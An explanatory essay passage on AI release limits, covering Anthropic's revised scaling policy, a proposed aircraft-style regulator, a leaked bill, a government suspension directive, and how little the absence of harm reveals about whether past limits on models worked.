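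The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy put less weight on deciding whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on assessing the overall risk, though Anthropic must still address the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company's regular Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

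There are good reasons for this change. A threshold doesn't account for benefits, and Anthropic had found that its models could approach one without anyone being able to tell whether they had passed it. An overall assessment can also include several pieces of evidence that are each too weak to show whether a model has passed a threshold.

When the harm from a capability has not been measured, an overall assessment depends on the kind of estimate that thresholds were meant to avoid. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its judgements about capability relied increasingly on subjective views instead of clear test results. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust must also approve. The policy requires outside review if the trust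 asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the published version leaves out important information.

The company also narrowed its promise to wait. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but won't commit to meeting that standard alone. It reasons that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It promises to delay only models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The November pause seems to have been discretionary, so the policy didn't require it and doesn't prevent Anthropic from ending it.

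#### Amodei's proposal for a regulator

Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic previously supported laws that only require companies to publish their safety procedures and report incidents, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and stricter rules might have missed the important ones. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview changed this by proving that the risks to cybersecurity were real.

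The June 2026 essay proposes regulating powerful models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

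The effect of a law that lets the government block releases on an unmeasured capability would depend on the law's wording. Amodei writes at one point that the government should block or reverse a release if the model doesn't "meet high standards of safety", and at another that it should have the power to do so if someone determines that the risks are unacceptable. A model with inconclusive test results fails under the first wording but passes under the second.

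The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because AI has no comparable record of failures. An AI tester could find out what a model can do and how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, but not how much harm would follow. A workable standard would have to be based on those two findings, and legislators would have to accept that it measures harm only indirectly.

#### The leaked bill and the June directive

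According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

A high standard protects companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic had reason to fear after June. But hardly any limit in this history would have met it. Nobody could have shown a court in April that releasing Mythos Preview would soon cause a catastrophe. For biological weapons, the evidence might become strong enough only when someone was close to carrying out an attack. Requiring the danger to be imminent works especially poorly when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the harm may be months away but the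 release can't be undone.

The directive let the government act within hours, which is valuable if a serious bypass is spreading. But the government did not give Anthropic its evidence in writing, and hundreds of millions of people lost access. Anthropic responded that it supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

A law could let the government act quickly on limited evidence but require stronger evidence to keep a limit in place. American federal courts already do something like this. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order on limited evidence, but one issued without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. A government could similarly restrict a model for two weeks on credible evidence of a serious bypass, then have to show more to continue. While the harm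 was still uncertain, the company and its users would face the restriction for the first two weeks, and the public would face the risk afterward if the government couldn't justify an extension. Two weeks would have been enough to compare the Amazon findings with what other models could do. It wouldn't be enough to measure the harm from biological misuse, so the standard for extending a limit would have to be lower when the possible damage is much greater.

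### What a limit without visible harm shows

| Limit | What ended it, or would end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | No visible harm, and similar models available | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4, biology safeguards | A finding that they were unnecessary | Became standard |
| Mythos Preview, no public access | A similar model with stronger safeguards | 9 weeks |
| Fable 5, export controls | A new classifier and closer work with the government | 18 days |
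| GPT-6.1 Astra, not released | Better behaviour in tests | Never released; a successor was |
| Anthropic's November pause | Better filters against misuse | In force in early December 2026 |

No catastrophe followed any of these decisions, which is what one would expect whether the limits worked or were unnecessary. The absence of harm is less informative when a limit works better. Suppose that before a limit the probability that a model is harmful is 40%, and that a harmful model would have only a 5% chance of causing visible harm under the limit. If no harm appears, the probability that the model is harmful falls only to 39%. If the developer had instead released the model fully, and a harmful model would then have had an 80% chance of causing visible harm, the same absence of harm would have lowered the probability to 12%.

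The period after a limit ends can reveal more about whether the limit prevented harm. GPT-2 is the clearest case. The feared flood of fake news did not appear while the full model was withheld or after it was released. This suggests that the limit prevented little, though people had nine months to prepare before the full release. The case is weak evidence about later models, which can do far more damage.

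The closest thing to a test of the Mythos Preview limit came when other companies published open-weight models with similar hacking skills. Cyberattacks using AI agents rose in the autumn of 2026, at about the time Anthropic judged that such models had arrived. If those models caused much of the rise, that would count in favour of the limit, because a general release in April might have brought the rise forward by several months, to a time when defenders had repaired fewer flaws. But investigators haven't traced the rise to particular models, and some attackers used older tools or resold access.

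The Fable 5 suspension provides almost no evidence about harm. The model had been public for three days, its safeguards sent most hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Even if the government's fears were justified, an attacker would have needed time to find a serious bypass and use it. The number of attacks in June would therefore be about the same whether or not the directive was needed. The suspension's drawbacks were easier to see, because customers lost a product they had been using.

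Counts of blocked requests can't show how many attacks Opus 4's safeguards prevented. Anthropic kept the safeguards because it couldn't rule out the danger, so their long use doesn't show that they were necessary.

Developers could make such cases easier to judge by recording their predictions when they impose a limit. In April, for example, Anthropic could have recorded how much it expected certain kinds of attack to increase in the three months after the release of an open-weight model equivalent to Mythos Preview, and how much smaller it expected the increase to be in software that Glasswing partners had repaired. Investigators could then have compared the repaired software with similar software that nobody had scanned. If attackers broke into both equally often, the head start probably achieved little. If they broke into the repaired software much less often, defenders used the time well,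 and Anthropic would have a better reason to limit its next model in the same way.
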